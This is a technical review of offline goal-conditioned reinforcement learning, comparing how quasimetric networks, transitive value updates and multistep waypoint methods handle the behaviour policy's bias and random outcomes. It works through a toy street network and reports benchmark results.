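The contrastive term, L_NCE, takes a batch of N recorded state-action pairs and the future states that followed them. For each future state g_i, the network has to identify the pair that led to it, using the negative distance as the score:

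L_NCE = −Σ_i log [exp(−d((s_i, a_i), g_i)) / Σ_j exp(−d((s_j, a_j), g_i))].

Each comparison involves several starts and one goal, so terms that depend only on the goal cancel. Myers and colleagues conclude that the only quasimetric that minimises this loss is the behaviour policy's successor distance. This is slightly too strong, because adding the same constant to every distance between different points preserves the triangle inequality and leaves all the comparisons unchanged. The one-step condition fixes the constant by putting a goal exactly one step from an action that is certain to reach it.

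The action-invariance term adds up the distances that should be zero:

L_𝓘 = Σ_i Σ_j d(s_i, (s_i, a_j)).

The double sum combines each state with the actions from the whole batch, including actions that nobody took in that state.

The third term, L_𝓣, compares the distance d from a state-action pair with a target d′, which is the distance from the recorded next state plus one step. The loss for each comparison is exp(d − d′) − d. If several next states are possible, the average loss is lowest when exp(−d) equals the average of exp(−d′), as the one-step condition requires. A squared error on the values exp(−d) would be lowest at the same d, but it would give hardly any training signal for distant goals. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of only 0.0067, so even a large relative error in that value is tiny in absolute terms.

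The full loss is

L = L_NCE + ζ (L_𝓘 + L_𝓣).

The weight ζ determines how far the result moves from the behaviour distance. L_NCE is lowest at the behaviour distance, while the other two terms, together with the triangle inequality, pull long distances down towards the optimum. For the single action at A, L_NCE is lowest at 3.95 steps if the pooled policy made the recordings, and the other terms pull the estimate towards 3. With a fixed weight, training can settle on a distance between the two.

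The theorem avoids a compromise because it uses the behaviour distance only as a starting point. To imitate this, Myers and colleagues say that 1/ζ should in theory fall from 1 towards 0 during training, so that the contrastive term fades out. In practice they keep ζ constant, at 0.01 in medium-sized locomotion environments and 0.1 elsewhere. Both values are below the theoretical schedule, in which ζ starts at 1 and rises without limit. The terms have different scales, so these values don't show how strongly each term influences the trained distance. But because the contrastive term never fades out, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained distance is optimal.

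Myers and colleagues choose ζ according to how much stitching and randomness they expect in an environment. This requires knowledge that the recordings may not provide, and they list a more principled way of setting ζ as future work. They also vary the goals used in L_𝓣. For navigate data, these come only from later in the same trajectory, while for stitch and explore data, random goals also get some weight. As in Quasimetric RL's offline experiments, the policy network also has an imitation term whose weight needs tuning for each environment.

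### What happens without each condition

Myers and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on the stitch data for the point maze with teleporters, removing one part at a time:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29.3 ± 2.2 |
| Next-state distances also adjust to reduce L_𝓣 | 18.7 ± 1.8 |
| Without L_𝓣 | 18.5 ± 2.1 |
| Without L_𝓘 | 13.3 ± 2.9 |
| Without L_NCE | 9.8 ± 1.7 |

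The margins are standard errors over six training runs. Every part helps by more than those margins, but the ranking of the weaker versions is less certain. The poor result without the contrastive term fits the theory, in which only that term keeps distances from becoming too short. The form of the one-step loss also matters, since success fell to about 16% with a squared error and about 15% with a cross-entropy loss.

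These results come from one maze that is hard for the method, where imitating the recorded actions without using any distance scored 31.5%. The tests remove whole terms but don't vary the weight ζ, so they don't show how the result changes as ζ grows. They also measure success rather than distance, so they don't show whether removing action invariance hurts because the distances fall back towards the behaviour policy's, as the theory predicts, or because the network becomes harder to train.

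Zheng and colleagues give a reason for keeping ζ small. If a simple loss pushes d(s, (s, a)) towards zero too hard, the network soon finds a trivial solution in which it encodes all states and actions as the same vector. Every distance is then zero. In their own method, which builds on Temporal Metric Distillation, they replace the action-invariance term with

(exp(−d(s, (s, a))) − 1)².

This loss needs no separate weight, and it is nearly flat close to zero, so small violations produce little gradient. But it is also nearly flat for large violations. For an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability p, the behaviour distance is −log p, and the slope of the loss there is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 for an action taken half the time and only about 0.02 for one taken 1% of the time. If training starts near the behaviour distance, the gradient is weakest for the rarest actions, where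 the behaviour policy's habits distort the distance most.

Action invariance still helped in their experiments. On the stitch data for the giant humanoid maze, their method succeeded 26.5% of the time with this condition. None of the alternatives they tried exceeded 11.3%, including dropping the condition and replacing it with expectile regression, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other and so approximates the maximum over actions from the data.

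## The view that the triangle inequality belongs in the value update

The quasimetric methods so far use networks that cannot break the triangle inequality. Another group of methods keeps an ordinary network and uses the inequality as a learning rule. For values, the inequality is V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) · V*(w, g), and the two sides are equal when w lies on a shortest route. A learner can therefore raise its estimate to the best product it can find:

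V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g),

with V(s, s) = 1 and V(s, s′) = γ whenever s′ is one step from s. The intermediate state w is known as a subgoal.

In terms of distances, this transitive update is path relaxation with a better starting point. Relaxing the recorded averages left the distance from A to G at 4 steps. The transitive update starts from single steps and initially gives every other pair a value of 0, which means infinitely far apart. In the street network, B to G and F to D are each 2 steps after the first round, and A to G is 3 steps after the second. These distances are all optimal, regardless of how often each driver made each trip.

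### From lookup tables to robots

The rule is as old as goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced DG ("distance to goal") learning and showed how to add relaxation to it. Without relaxation, DG learning is a TD method. After a step from s to s′, it moves the estimated distance for the chosen action towards one step plus the smallest distance from s′. The same step can update the distances to all goals, whichever goal the agent was heading for. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* reports that with changing goals this needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning.

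That second paper also restricts the choice of subgoals to a few landmark states. The agent periodically uses the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method, to find the shortest distance between every pair of landmarks. In a small grid world, the landmark version learned faster at first but eventually reached goals less often, partly because the landmarks constrained its routes.

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning*, applied the update to every pair of states. Let F(s, a, g) be the total reward for going from s to g with a as the first action. With a reward of −1 per step, this is minus the distance. After each real step, the agent treats its current state w as a junction and updates every start, first action and goal:

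F(s, a, g) ← max { F(s, a, g), F(s, a, w) + max over a′ of F(w, a′, g) }.

The inner maximum lets a planned route leave w by a different action from the one the agent took there. In one test, an agent made two training trips through the middle of an H-shaped maze, then had to travel from the start of one trip to the goal of the other. It took the shortest path, while a Q-learning agent with the same experience kept walking into a wall. On the two street trips, this rule also gives 3 for A to G, because the route can switch from the first driver's to the second's at B.

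Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues (2020) built whole trajectories in a similar way, by predicting a middle state and then filling in each half. But *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods using the transitive update without explicit planning had worked only in grids and two-dimensional mazes.

### Why log T rounds can be enough

TD learning extends correct values by one step per round. If all one-step values are correct, a goal 1,000 steps away needs 999 more rounds. The transitive update can double the distance each round. Suppose the values are correct for every pair of states up to 2ⁿ steps apart. For a pair up to twice as far apart, the midpoint of a shortest route splits it into two parts of at most 2ⁿ steps. The values for both parts are already correct, so their product is too. After ten rounds, the values are correct for every pair up to 1,024 steps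 apart.

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a lookup table that contains every possible transition. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the longest finite shortest-path distance, rounded up. The limit is the optimal distance if actions have deterministic outcomes, but only the best-case distance if outcomes are random, a problem that a later section discusses.

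Transitive updates reduce how many times one estimate depends on another, but they don't necessarily reduce computation. A full round tries every subgoal for every pair of states, which takes a billion combinations with 1,000 states. With a neural network, each round of estimates adds errors, so using ten rounds instead of 999 could greatly reduce the accumulated error.

The split doesn't have to be in the middle. When the subgoal is a random point on the route, the longer part averages at most about three-quarters of the whole. Park and colleagues use this to derive a bound of log T / log(4/3) rounds, or about 24 for 1,000 steps. Their calculation uses the larger of two average depths instead of the average of the larger depth, so it somewhat understates the number of rounds. Jeon and Lee use standard results on random trees to confirm that the growth is logarithmic. They point out that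 in the worst case, when every split falls next to an endpoint, the number of rounds is still proportional to T.

### Why a free maximum picks overestimates

Trying all subgoals is safe when the values are exact. With learned values, it tends to select estimates that are too optimistic, as Q-learning's maximum over actions does. Suppose a goal is 100 steps away down a corridor. The true total distance is the same through each of the 99 states in between, so only the errors determine which one is selected. If each learned leg has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one step, the selected total is on average about 3.5 steps too short.

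Jeon and Lee tested a similar situation with a simulated combination lock. Its states form a line, and in each state one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other returns it to the start. All subgoals on the way to a goal are equally good. Training that favoured the more optimistic targets gave larger distance errors than training that treated high and low targets equally. On their robot benchmarks, favouring optimistic targets made no consistent difference to success.

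Park and colleagues tested two methods that search more freely for subgoals. One takes the best of eight random states from the data, and the other trains a separate network to propose a subgoal. Neither exceeded 2% success on any of three long robot tasks. Over-optimism may not be the only reason for these low scores, since eight random states from a large maze will rarely include a useful subgoal.

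### The Transitive RL loss

Transitive RL restricts the search in two ways. It takes the state, subgoal and goal from the same recorded trajectory, in that order, and it replaces the maximum with expectile regression. Let i, k and j be their positions on the trajectory, with i ≤ k < j. The loss is

L(Q) = E[ω(s_i, s_j) · D_κ(Q(s_i, a_i, s_j), Q̄(s_i, a_i, s_k) · Q̄(s_k, a_k, s_j))].

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network, and D_κ measures the error between the prediction and the target, weighted by κ if the prediction is too low and by 1 − κ if it is too high. At κ = 0.5 the regression is symmetric and fits the average target. Park and colleagues use 0.7, so underestimates count 7/3 times as much as overestimates of the same size. For segments of zero or one step, the loss uses the exact values 1 and γ.

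The weight ω = 1/(1 + d)^λ, where d is the current distance estimate, gives short segments more influence because the long ones depend on them. With λ = 0.7, a pair 99 steps apart gets about 1/25 of the weight of a pair at distance zero. The weighting seems to be the least important part of the method. Park and colleagues turned it off (λ = 0) on all three of their long tasks, and Jeon and Lee found no benefit from it in a giant maze for a humanoid robot.

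The other two parts matter more. Success fell substantially when Park and colleagues drew subgoals at random from the data. A random state is rarely on the way to the goal, so the learner would need a much higher κ to pick out the few useful ones, and a high κ makes training unstable. In the giant humanoid maze, κ = 0.7 did much better than 0.5, although 0.5 was good enough in a medium-sized maze and on one manipulation task.

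### Transitive RL on the two trips

The recorded trips were A → B → D → E → C → G and F → B → C → G. Only the first trip contains both A and G, so every target for this pair comes from it:

| Subgoal | First leg | Second leg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 4, turning towards D | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The distance from A to G therefore stays at 5. The second driver's two-step route from B to G doesn't help, because the loss uses the action recorded at B on the first trip. The network stores separate values for the two turns at B, 4 steps via D and 2 via C. Expectile regression doesn't lower the estimate, since all the targets for A to G are equal. As with contrastive learning, the agent at A would still take the four-step toll road.

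Park and colleagues' method uses action values, although they first explain the idea with values that depend only on states. The state-value version would do better here, because both trips would train the same value for B to G, and the distance from A would settle between 3 and 5.

Transitive RL can still combine trips in some cases. If another driver had covered one of the legs faster after the same first action, the shorter time would lower the estimate for that leg and for longer journeys that use it.

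### How the recordings still matter

Expectile regression only approaches the maximum, so its answer depends on how often the good route appears. Suppose someone adds a third trip, A → B → C → G. There are now two recorded ways from A to C after the same first action, one of two steps and one of four. With γ = 0.9, a lookup table would settle on these distances:

| Share of training examples with the two-step route | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.9 |
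|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| One in ten | 3.78 | 3.55 | 2.95 |

The optimal distance is 2 in every case. Raising κ brings the estimate closer to 2, but also brings back the bias toward overestimates that expectile regression was meant to reduce. Quasimetric RL with exact constraints would give 2 even if the short route appeared only once.

The Transitive RL loss always takes s and g from one trajectory, so the result depends on which states the behaviour policy visited on the same trajectory. Chowdhury and colleagues prove directly from this sampling rule that the loss produces targets only for pairs that occur in the right order on a common trajectory. In a lookup table, every other pair keeps its initial value. A neural network may change those values, but only by generalising from the pairs it trains on.

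In the street network, 18 of the 20 pairs with a route between them receive targets. The other two are F to D and F to E. D is two steps from F, and the recordings contain both steps, but no driver made them on the same trip. In larger datasets, most pairs receive no target. If we draw a state and a goal at random from the point-maze stitch data, the goal comes later on the same trajectory about once in 10,000 draws.

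Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, Grounded Transitive RL, draws half of its training goals from the whole dataset and gives each a one-step TD target. Restricting it to goals from the same trajectory lowered success on every task they tested, by up to 60.6 percentage points. But these targets aren't always useful. For F to D, the one-step target uses the action that the driver from F took next, the turn towards C. No recorded route leads from there to D, so in a lookup table the target stays at 0. The distance from A to G also stays at 5. Dhiman and colleagues' free choice of action at the junction would solve both cases, at the risk of picking overestimates.

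Testing with lookup tables disadvantages methods designed for robots that make many small movements. A single movement often changes the remaining distance very little, so a network that generalises well enough may learn similar values for different actions in the same place and join the trips that way.

### Recursive value learning

Jeon and Lee's method, DCRL, separates two tasks that Transitive RL combines in one loss. It splits a recorded segment at its midpoint, then splits each half, and so on down to single steps. An eight-step segment gives 15 pieces, eight of which are single steps. DCRL trains on the shortest pieces first and works up to the whole segment, so the value of each longer piece depends on values of shorter pieces that have just been updated.

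This part uses symmetric regression and one fixed subgoal, so it doesn't select between noisy candidates. It also learns only how long the recorded route took. Jeon and Lee show that the excess length of a route is at least the sum of the excesses of its two parts. Even when both short distances are correct, their sum isn't the optimal long distance if the subgoal is a detour. In the first street trip, for example, A to D in two steps is optimal, and so is D to G in three, but together they are two steps longer than the best route from A to G.

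To find shorter routes, DCRL adds a second loss that compares Q(s_i, a_i, g) with γⁿ times the value n steps later on the same trajectory. The goals can come from anywhere in the data, and expectile regression favours high targets. This loss can combine trajectories, but it again uses the recorded action at the later state. In a lookup table, DCRL would therefore also leave the distance from A to G at 5 and fail to connect F to D.

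The order of training mattered. In the giant humanoid maze, DCRL succeeded 93% of the time, but 18% when it trained on long segments before short ones. Splitting at random points instead of midpoints gave almost the same result, 92%. On ten standard tasks, the average fell from 68% to 39% without the recursive ordering and to 45% without the second loss. In the combination lock, ordering made no clear difference up to about 1,000 states. At 2,048 states, the average error on long distances was 9.1 steps without the ordering, about the same as for TD learning, while the full method's error had barely grown.

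### Comparisons with quasimetric networks

All three recent papers compare their methods with Quasimetric RL on OGBench. These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Tasks | Quasimetric RL | Transitive RL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five long tasks (Jeon and Lee) | 1 | 45 | 64 (DCRL) |
| Ten standard tasks (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 12.2 | 55.2 | 72.7 (Grounded Transitive RL) |
| Five stitch tasks (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 24.8 | 9.8 | 35.2 (Grounded Transitive RL) |

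Park and colleagues' main comparison covers three of the long tasks, each with about a billion recorded transitions. In the giant humanoid maze, Transitive RL scored 79% and Quasimetric RL scored 3%. Transitive RL scored 97% on a 4 × 5 button puzzle and 51% on a 4 × 6 one, while Quasimetric RL scored 0% on both. Jeon and Lee's main table repeats the 79% for the maze, but another of their comparisons gives Transitive RL 54% there, so the size of DCRL's lead in that maze is uncertain.

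The methods also differ in the rest of their learning rules, so these gaps do not show that the inequality works better in the update than in the network. Kang and colleagues found that Quasimetric RL almost never succeeded at manipulation even with a different network, so its zero scores on the puzzles may have little to do with its architecture.

A method can also score well without learning optimal distances. In the giant humanoid maze, plain Monte Carlo estimation, which learns the behaviour distance, matched Transitive RL at 79%. It did worse on the puzzles, scoring 47% and 37%. In the large ant maze with navigate data, contrastive learning scored 85%, Quasimetric RL 67% and Transitive RL 46%.

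Transitive RL loses its advantage on the stitch tasks, which test the same-trajectory rule most directly. Quasimetric RL's higher average comes mainly from the large point maze, where it scored 84% and no other method exceeded 34%. Across the other four stitch tasks, it averaged 10%. With navigate data from the same point maze, Quasimetric RL scored 7%, so even its best result depended heavily on how the data was collected.

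## The view that some dependence on the data policy is worth keeping

The methods so far treat the influence of the behaviour policy as an error, even when they fail to remove all of it. Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE) keeps some of it on purpose. In *Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances* (2026), the published version of their 2025 paper, Zheng, Myers and colleagues describe a tension between one-step updates, which find shortest paths in theory, and multistep returns, which lack that guarantee but often work better in practice. They say that MQE learns a "Bellman optimal Q function under the bias of behavioral dynamics", and they accept this bias in exchange for better results on distant goals.

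### The multistep update

MQE keeps the quasimetric network of Temporal Metric Distillation and its action invariance, the condition that committing to an action adds no distance. It drops the contrastive term. It also replaces the next state in the one-step condition with a waypoint w, a state k recorded steps later on the same trajectory:

exp(−d((s, a), g)) ← E[γᵏ · exp(−d(w, g))].

If only one outcome is possible, the distance from (s, a) to g becomes k steps plus the distance from w to g. With probability p, k is 1. Otherwise it is drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter λ, which favours nearby waypoints. k is capped so that the waypoint never lies beyond the goal used in training. In the simulated tasks without images, Zheng and colleagues use p = 0.2 and λ = 0.95. Before the cap, k averages about 16, and 24% of waypoints are the next state.

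The first action from s is an input to the distance, but the behaviour policy chose the remaining k − 1 actions before the waypoint w. There are none of these when k = 1 and 15 when k = 16. The update therefore describes an agent that picks the best action, follows the behaviour policy to the next waypoint, and only then picks again.

In the street network, the only recorded trip from A is A → B → D → E → C → G. Action invariance puts G two steps from B, since the agent can turn towards C there. The targets for the distance from A to G are then:

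| Waypoint | Steps to the waypoint | Distance from there to G | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| G | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Only the one-step waypoint lets the agent reconsider the turn at B. With γ = 0.9 and 24% one-step waypoints, a lookup table would converge to 4.48 steps, so the agent would still take the four-step toll road. The table would converge to 4.89 steps with p = 0 and to the optimal 3 with only one-step waypoints.

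The quasimetric network cannot fit all of these targets at once. If B is one step from A and G is two steps from B, the network can't put G more than three steps from A, so training has to shorten the long distance, lengthen the short ones, or do some of both. Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, caution that MQE can be sensitive to a mismatch between the quasimetric assumption and the values it has to learn. It is unclear how much of the behaviour policy's detour remains in a trained network, because Zheng and colleagues measure success and plot a few learned distances but don't report how far these are from the true ones.

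### What the theorem guarantees

Zheng and colleagues prove a guarantee for the tabular setting, where a lookup table stores every distance. Suppose the behaviour policy β gives every state-action pair some probability. Fit the distance with the multistep and action-invariance losses, apply path relaxation, and let a policy π always take the action with the smallest distance to the goal. Then

V^π(s, g) ≥ V^β(s, g) for every state s and goal g.

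The theorem guarantees only that the extracted policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy, which is much weaker than recovering the optimum. The behaviour policy itself meets this condition, so in the ten-step corridor a policy that still takes 100 steps would satisfy the theorem. The Temporal Metric Distillation theorem also assumes full coverage, but it establishes that the distance itself converges to the optimal one.

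The proof treats the algorithm as a fitting step followed by an extraction step, and concludes that the new policy's successor distances never exceed those of the behaviour policy. The extraction step holds up if the fit has recovered the behaviour policy's successor distance. Write Ṽ and Q̃ for the values after relaxation. Each one corresponds to a plan made of stretches of behaviour-policy travel, with a free choice of action where the stretches join. For a goal the agent has not yet reached, this gives

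V^β(s, g) ≤ Ṽ(s, g) ≤ max over a of Q̃(s, a, g) ≤ γ E[Ṽ(s′, g)],

where s′ is the state after the best action. Applying the same inequalities at s′, and at every later state until the agent arrives, shows that V^π(s, g) is at least Ṽ(s, g), and so at least V^β(s, g).

The fitting step is the weak point because, before relaxation, its loss ties the distance from a state-action pair to the distances from later states, but doesn't tie the distance from a state to the distances from its own actions. One solution sets all distances between states to zero and gives every state-action pair the same distance, −log E[γᵏ], to every goal. Each prediction then matches its target, but all actions look equally good, and the extracted policy might never reach the goal. The theorem must therefore also assume that fitting finds the behaviour distance rather than this solution.

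The paper has two smaller slips that don't affect the guarantee. It applies path relaxation once and treats the result as a quasimetric, although relaxation generally has to be repeated. It also gives the loss for a prediction d and a target d′ as exp(d − d′) − d′, which keeps falling as d shrinks if the target is fixed. Myers and colleagues' version ends in −d and is lowest at d = d′, so the final −d′ is probably a misprint.

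The theorem gives no reason to use distant waypoints, because an agent that takes the best action according to the plain behaviour distance already does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The case for waypoints must therefore depend on how accurately a neural network can learn.

### Why long steps might be worth the bias

The argument for long steps is that errors in one-step TD learning build up over distance. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on combination locks like Jeon and Lee's, with 256 to 4,096 states, comparing one-step Q-learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little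 or not at all.

The largest maze in Zheng and colleagues' tests takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. With one-step targets, the value of the far end depends on a chain of nearly 4,000 estimates, but waypoints 16 steps apart on average shorten the chain to about 250.

However, the lock test measures the benefit of long steps without the bias they can introduce. Park and colleagues chose datasets for which the one-step and 64-step versions have the same optimal values, so following the recorded actions introduced no bias. Jeon and Lee's error bounds similarly assume that n-step targets are exact relative to the optimal distance. Neither result shows that, on ordinary datasets, long steps reduce accumulated error by more than the bias they add.

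The plain n-step return has a well-known bias when the policy that collected the data differs from the policy being learned. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) describes this bias and says that large systems use the return anyway because it is simple to implement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that, with offline data, it becomes unclear which policy the learned value describes.

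### Changing the waypoints

Zheng and colleagues varied the waypoint rule on the stitch data for the giant humanoid maze. The middle column gives the share of waypoints that are the next state, calculated from the standard settings and ignoring the cap at the goal:

| Waypoint rule | One-step share | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of one-step and geometric | 24% | 26.5 |
| Geometric only | 5% | 22.1 |
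| Uniform from 1 to 50 steps | 2% | 17.8 |
| Uniform from 1 step up to the cap | varies | 18.9 |
| Always 50 steps | 0% | 1.7 |
| Always 1 step | 100% | 0 |

Some long steps and some short ones were clearly necessary. Waypoints drawn uniformly from 1 to 50 steps still gave 17.8%, although they are further away on average than those of the mixture. The near-failure with a fixed 50 steps is therefore probably due more to the lack of short waypoints than to the average length.

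One-step targets may have scored 0% partly because MQE needs something to stop its distances from collapsing to zero, and not only because errors compound. Without the contrastive term, nothing in the one-step version rules out the useless solution in which every distance is zero. Mixed waypoints do rule it out. If every distance were zero, the targets for a distant goal would average about 15 steps at the experiments' discount factor, while the triangle inequality would limit every such distance to one step. Temporal Metric Distillation, which uses one-step targets but keeps the contrastive term, scored 6.3% in the same maze.

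Waypoints alone were not enough either. Success fell to 7.9% without action invariance, and replacing it with expectile regression did little better. The best version of MQE therefore combines targets that follow the behaviour policy with a condition that removes some of that policy's influence.

### Tests on a real robot arm

Zheng and colleagues also trained MQE on BridgeData, a collection of recordings in which a robot arm performs single tasks, such as putting a banana on a plate. The agent saw a camera image and an image of the goal. Some goals combined tasks in ways that no recording did. These included goals that required moving up to four objects in sequence and one that required opening a drawer before placing a mushroom inside.

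The comparison included goal-conditioned imitation, GCIQL (a TD method that uses expectile regression) and Temporal Representation Alignment (TRA), which learns matching representations of present and future states but doesn't explicitly improve on the recorded policy. Each method had 15 attempts at each task, and the table counts complete successes:

| Task | MQE | Imitation | GCIQL | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
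| Move one object | 12 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Open a drawer and place an object | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MQE's advantage is largest on the four multi-stage tasks, where it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, compared with 8 for TRA, 4 for GCIQL and 1 for imitation. Results for single tasks are less certain because each had only 15 attempts, and two successes against none could easily be chance. The pooled result is good evidence that MQE can join separately recorded tasks on real hardware. It is weaker evidence that keeping the bias helps, because none of the other methods used a quasimetric network to aim for the optimal distance.

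### When short segments hide the cost

Park and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on n-step returns implicitly assume the recordings are "near-optimal within short segments". If a recorded arm moves fairly directly from the table to the plate, following it for 16 steps wastes little time. Most of the inefficiency then comes from how the segments are joined, and MQE can choose again at each waypoint. The BridgeData tasks and the stitch mazes both fit this assumption, so good results there might not show how much the bias hurts performance on worse data.

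The explore data are a harder test because they contain random changes of direction. MQE reached 67.7% on these data in the large ant maze, where no other method in the comparison exceeded 4%. This suggests that MQE does not need efficient segments. It may succeed here because aimless movement lengthens many distances in a similar way, which leaves the ranking of actions intact, as in the corridor. Zheng and colleagues also gave imitation very little weight there, 0.003 compared with 0.1 for the navigate ant mazes, so training did little to make the policy copy the wandering.

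Elsewhere the bias appears to hurt performance. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) compared value-learning rules on robot tasks after further practice in the environment. On a task with three cubes, one-step learning succeeded 11.1% of the time and plain n-step learning 0.7%. On a task with several kinds of object, n-step learning did better, succeeding 95.1% of the time against 90.6% for one-step learning. Whether long steps help therefore depends on the task. These agents could also gather new data to correct their estimates, unlike agents trained only on a fixed dataset.

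The same comparison suggests that the bias may be avoidable. A rule that uses the recorded stretches as inequalities instead of targets reached 36.2% on the three-cube task and 95.4% on the other task. When nothing is random, a recorded route gives only an upper bound on the distance, so such an inequality would never pull the estimated distance from A to G in the street network up from 3 towards 5, as MQE's longer targets do. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) describes another approach, which removes a pessimistic bias by using a longer horizon for the value estimate than for the actions the policy commits to.

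## Whether the distances stay correct when outcomes are random

In an environment without randomness, the agent can repeat any recorded step. Both methods rely on this: quasimetric RL treats a recorded step as an upper limit on distance, and the transitive update gives every recorded step a value of γ. If chance decides where a step leads, the same action might take the agent somewhere else. Both methods then target the best-case distance, which is the fewest steps to a goal if every random outcome is favorable.

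### When chance picks the street at B

The recorded trips were A → B → D → E → C → G and F → B → C → G. Suppose cars at B have only one action, which sends half of them to C and half to D at random. The recorded states are the same as before. The trip from B to G takes either two steps or four, with an average of three, so the average from A is four. No policy can do better, because there are no alternative actions to choose.

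Quasimetric RL with exact constraints still returns 3. Its constraint d(s, s′) ≤ 1 involves two states but not the action between them, so it is the same whether a driver chose the street or ended up on it by chance. Wang and colleagues state that they derive the method for deterministic environments. They justify the constraint by arguing that the optimal distance from s to s′ can't exceed 1 if somebody has gone from s to s′ in one step. This argument fails when outcomes are random. A car at B reaches C after one step half the time and after three steps the other half, so the optimal expected distance from B to C is 2. The true distances therefore violate the constraint, and the method can never return them.

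The exact constraints ignore how often each trip occurs. That helped when the frequencies reflected the drivers' habits, but here they reflect the odds, which affect the correct distance. If chance sends nine cars in ten towards D, the correct distance from A to G rises from 4 to 4.8, while the exact constraints still give 3. The relaxed training loss gave 3.71 and 4.41 in the two cases. These are closer to the correct distances, but only by accident, since they depend on the tolerance ε.

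*Learning The Minimum Action Distance* describes the same error. It defines the best-case distance as the minimum number of decisions needed to get from one state to another, and proves that this is the largest function satisfying constraints like those of Quasimetric RL. When outcomes are random, this distance is only a lower bound on the number of steps any policy needs.

Temporal Metric Distillation can tell chance from choice because it gives each state-action pair its own distance. Choosing an action costs nothing, and the one-step average then covers everything that might follow. When drivers choose at B, there are two actions with one outcome each, and the distance from A to G is 3. When chance decides, there is one action with two outcomes. At γ = 0.99 this gives

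V(B, G) = ½ (0.99² + 0.99⁴) = 0.9703,

V(A, G) = 0.99 × 0.9703 = 0.9606,

which converts to 3.995 steps. The small gap from 4 comes from discounting. How often the drivers took each action doesn't affect this calculation, but how often each outcome followed an action does, as it should. The method does need to know the actions. From a video of the cars alone, nobody could tell which of the two situations produced the trips.

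### Which distances obey the triangle inequality

Papers differ on how randomness affects the triangle inequality. *NFTR* (2026) presents the optimal distance as a quasimetric "under deterministic dynamics". But Wang and colleagues' proof of the inequality also covers random outcomes, and they need determinism only for their learning objective. Myers and colleagues warned in 2024 that hitting times, the number of steps until first arrival, violate the inequality when outcomes are random. Whether they do depends on how the definition treats trips that never arrive.

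The street network where the outcome at B is random shows the difference. A car that goes from B to C continues to G and never reaches D.

| Distance | A to G | B to D | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 3 | 1 | holds |
| Average over successful trips | 4 | 1 | can fail |
| Lowest expected number of steps | 4 | infinite | holds |
| Converted from the discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 3.995 | 70 | holds |

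The best-case distance obeys the triangle inequality because joining two shortest routes gives a possible route. A quasimetric network can therefore represent the wrong distance of 3 as easily as the right distance of 4, so building the inequality into the network doesn't prevent the error.

The average length of successful trips can violate the triangle inequality. If the earlier junction J is halfway between B and C, going from B to G through J takes 2 steps, but the average from B to G is 3.

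Expected hitting times under the best policy obey the triangle inequality, but any chance of never reaching the goal makes them infinite. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) also notes that they can be infinite for a fixed policy. When they are infinite, the inequality holds trivially, but the distance is of little use because it can't distinguish an action that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 1% of the time.

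Discounted values avoid this because a failed trip simply contributes zero. If the agent arrives in a fixed number of steps with probability q and otherwise never arrives, the risk adds

log(1/q) / log(1/γ)

steps to the distance. The successor distance gives the same result. There are other solutions. *Hitting time for Markov decision process* (2022) builds a hitting time from PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages, and concludes that it is a quasimetric as well.

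The discount factor therefore determines how much a risk adds to the distance. An even chance of never arriving adds about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995. If a safe back road from B to D took 30 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 would still take the direct street, while one with γ = 0.99 would take the back road. Both agents' distances would be correct for their own discount factors.

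### Why more data do not correct the transitive update

Chowdhury and colleagues prove in their paper on Grounded Transitive RL that the transitive update converges to the best-case distance. They draw an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action can lead there with any probability above zero. Let d_G(s, g) be the smallest number of arrows from s to g. If the data contain every arrow, repeating the update in a lookup table leads to

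V(s, g) = γ^(d_G(s, g)).

The value γ^(d_G(s, g)) is never below the optimal one. Every trip from s to g follows the arrows, so it takes at least d_G(s, g) steps and its discounted reward is at most this value. The two values are equal only if some policy is certain to reach g in exactly d_G(s, g) steps.

The error comes from the starting values. The update sets V(s, s′) = γ for every recorded step, which is correct only if some action is certain to lead from s to s′. Multiplying the correct values for two legs of a journey does not cause an overestimate, even when outcomes are random, because the product never exceeds the correct value for the whole journey.

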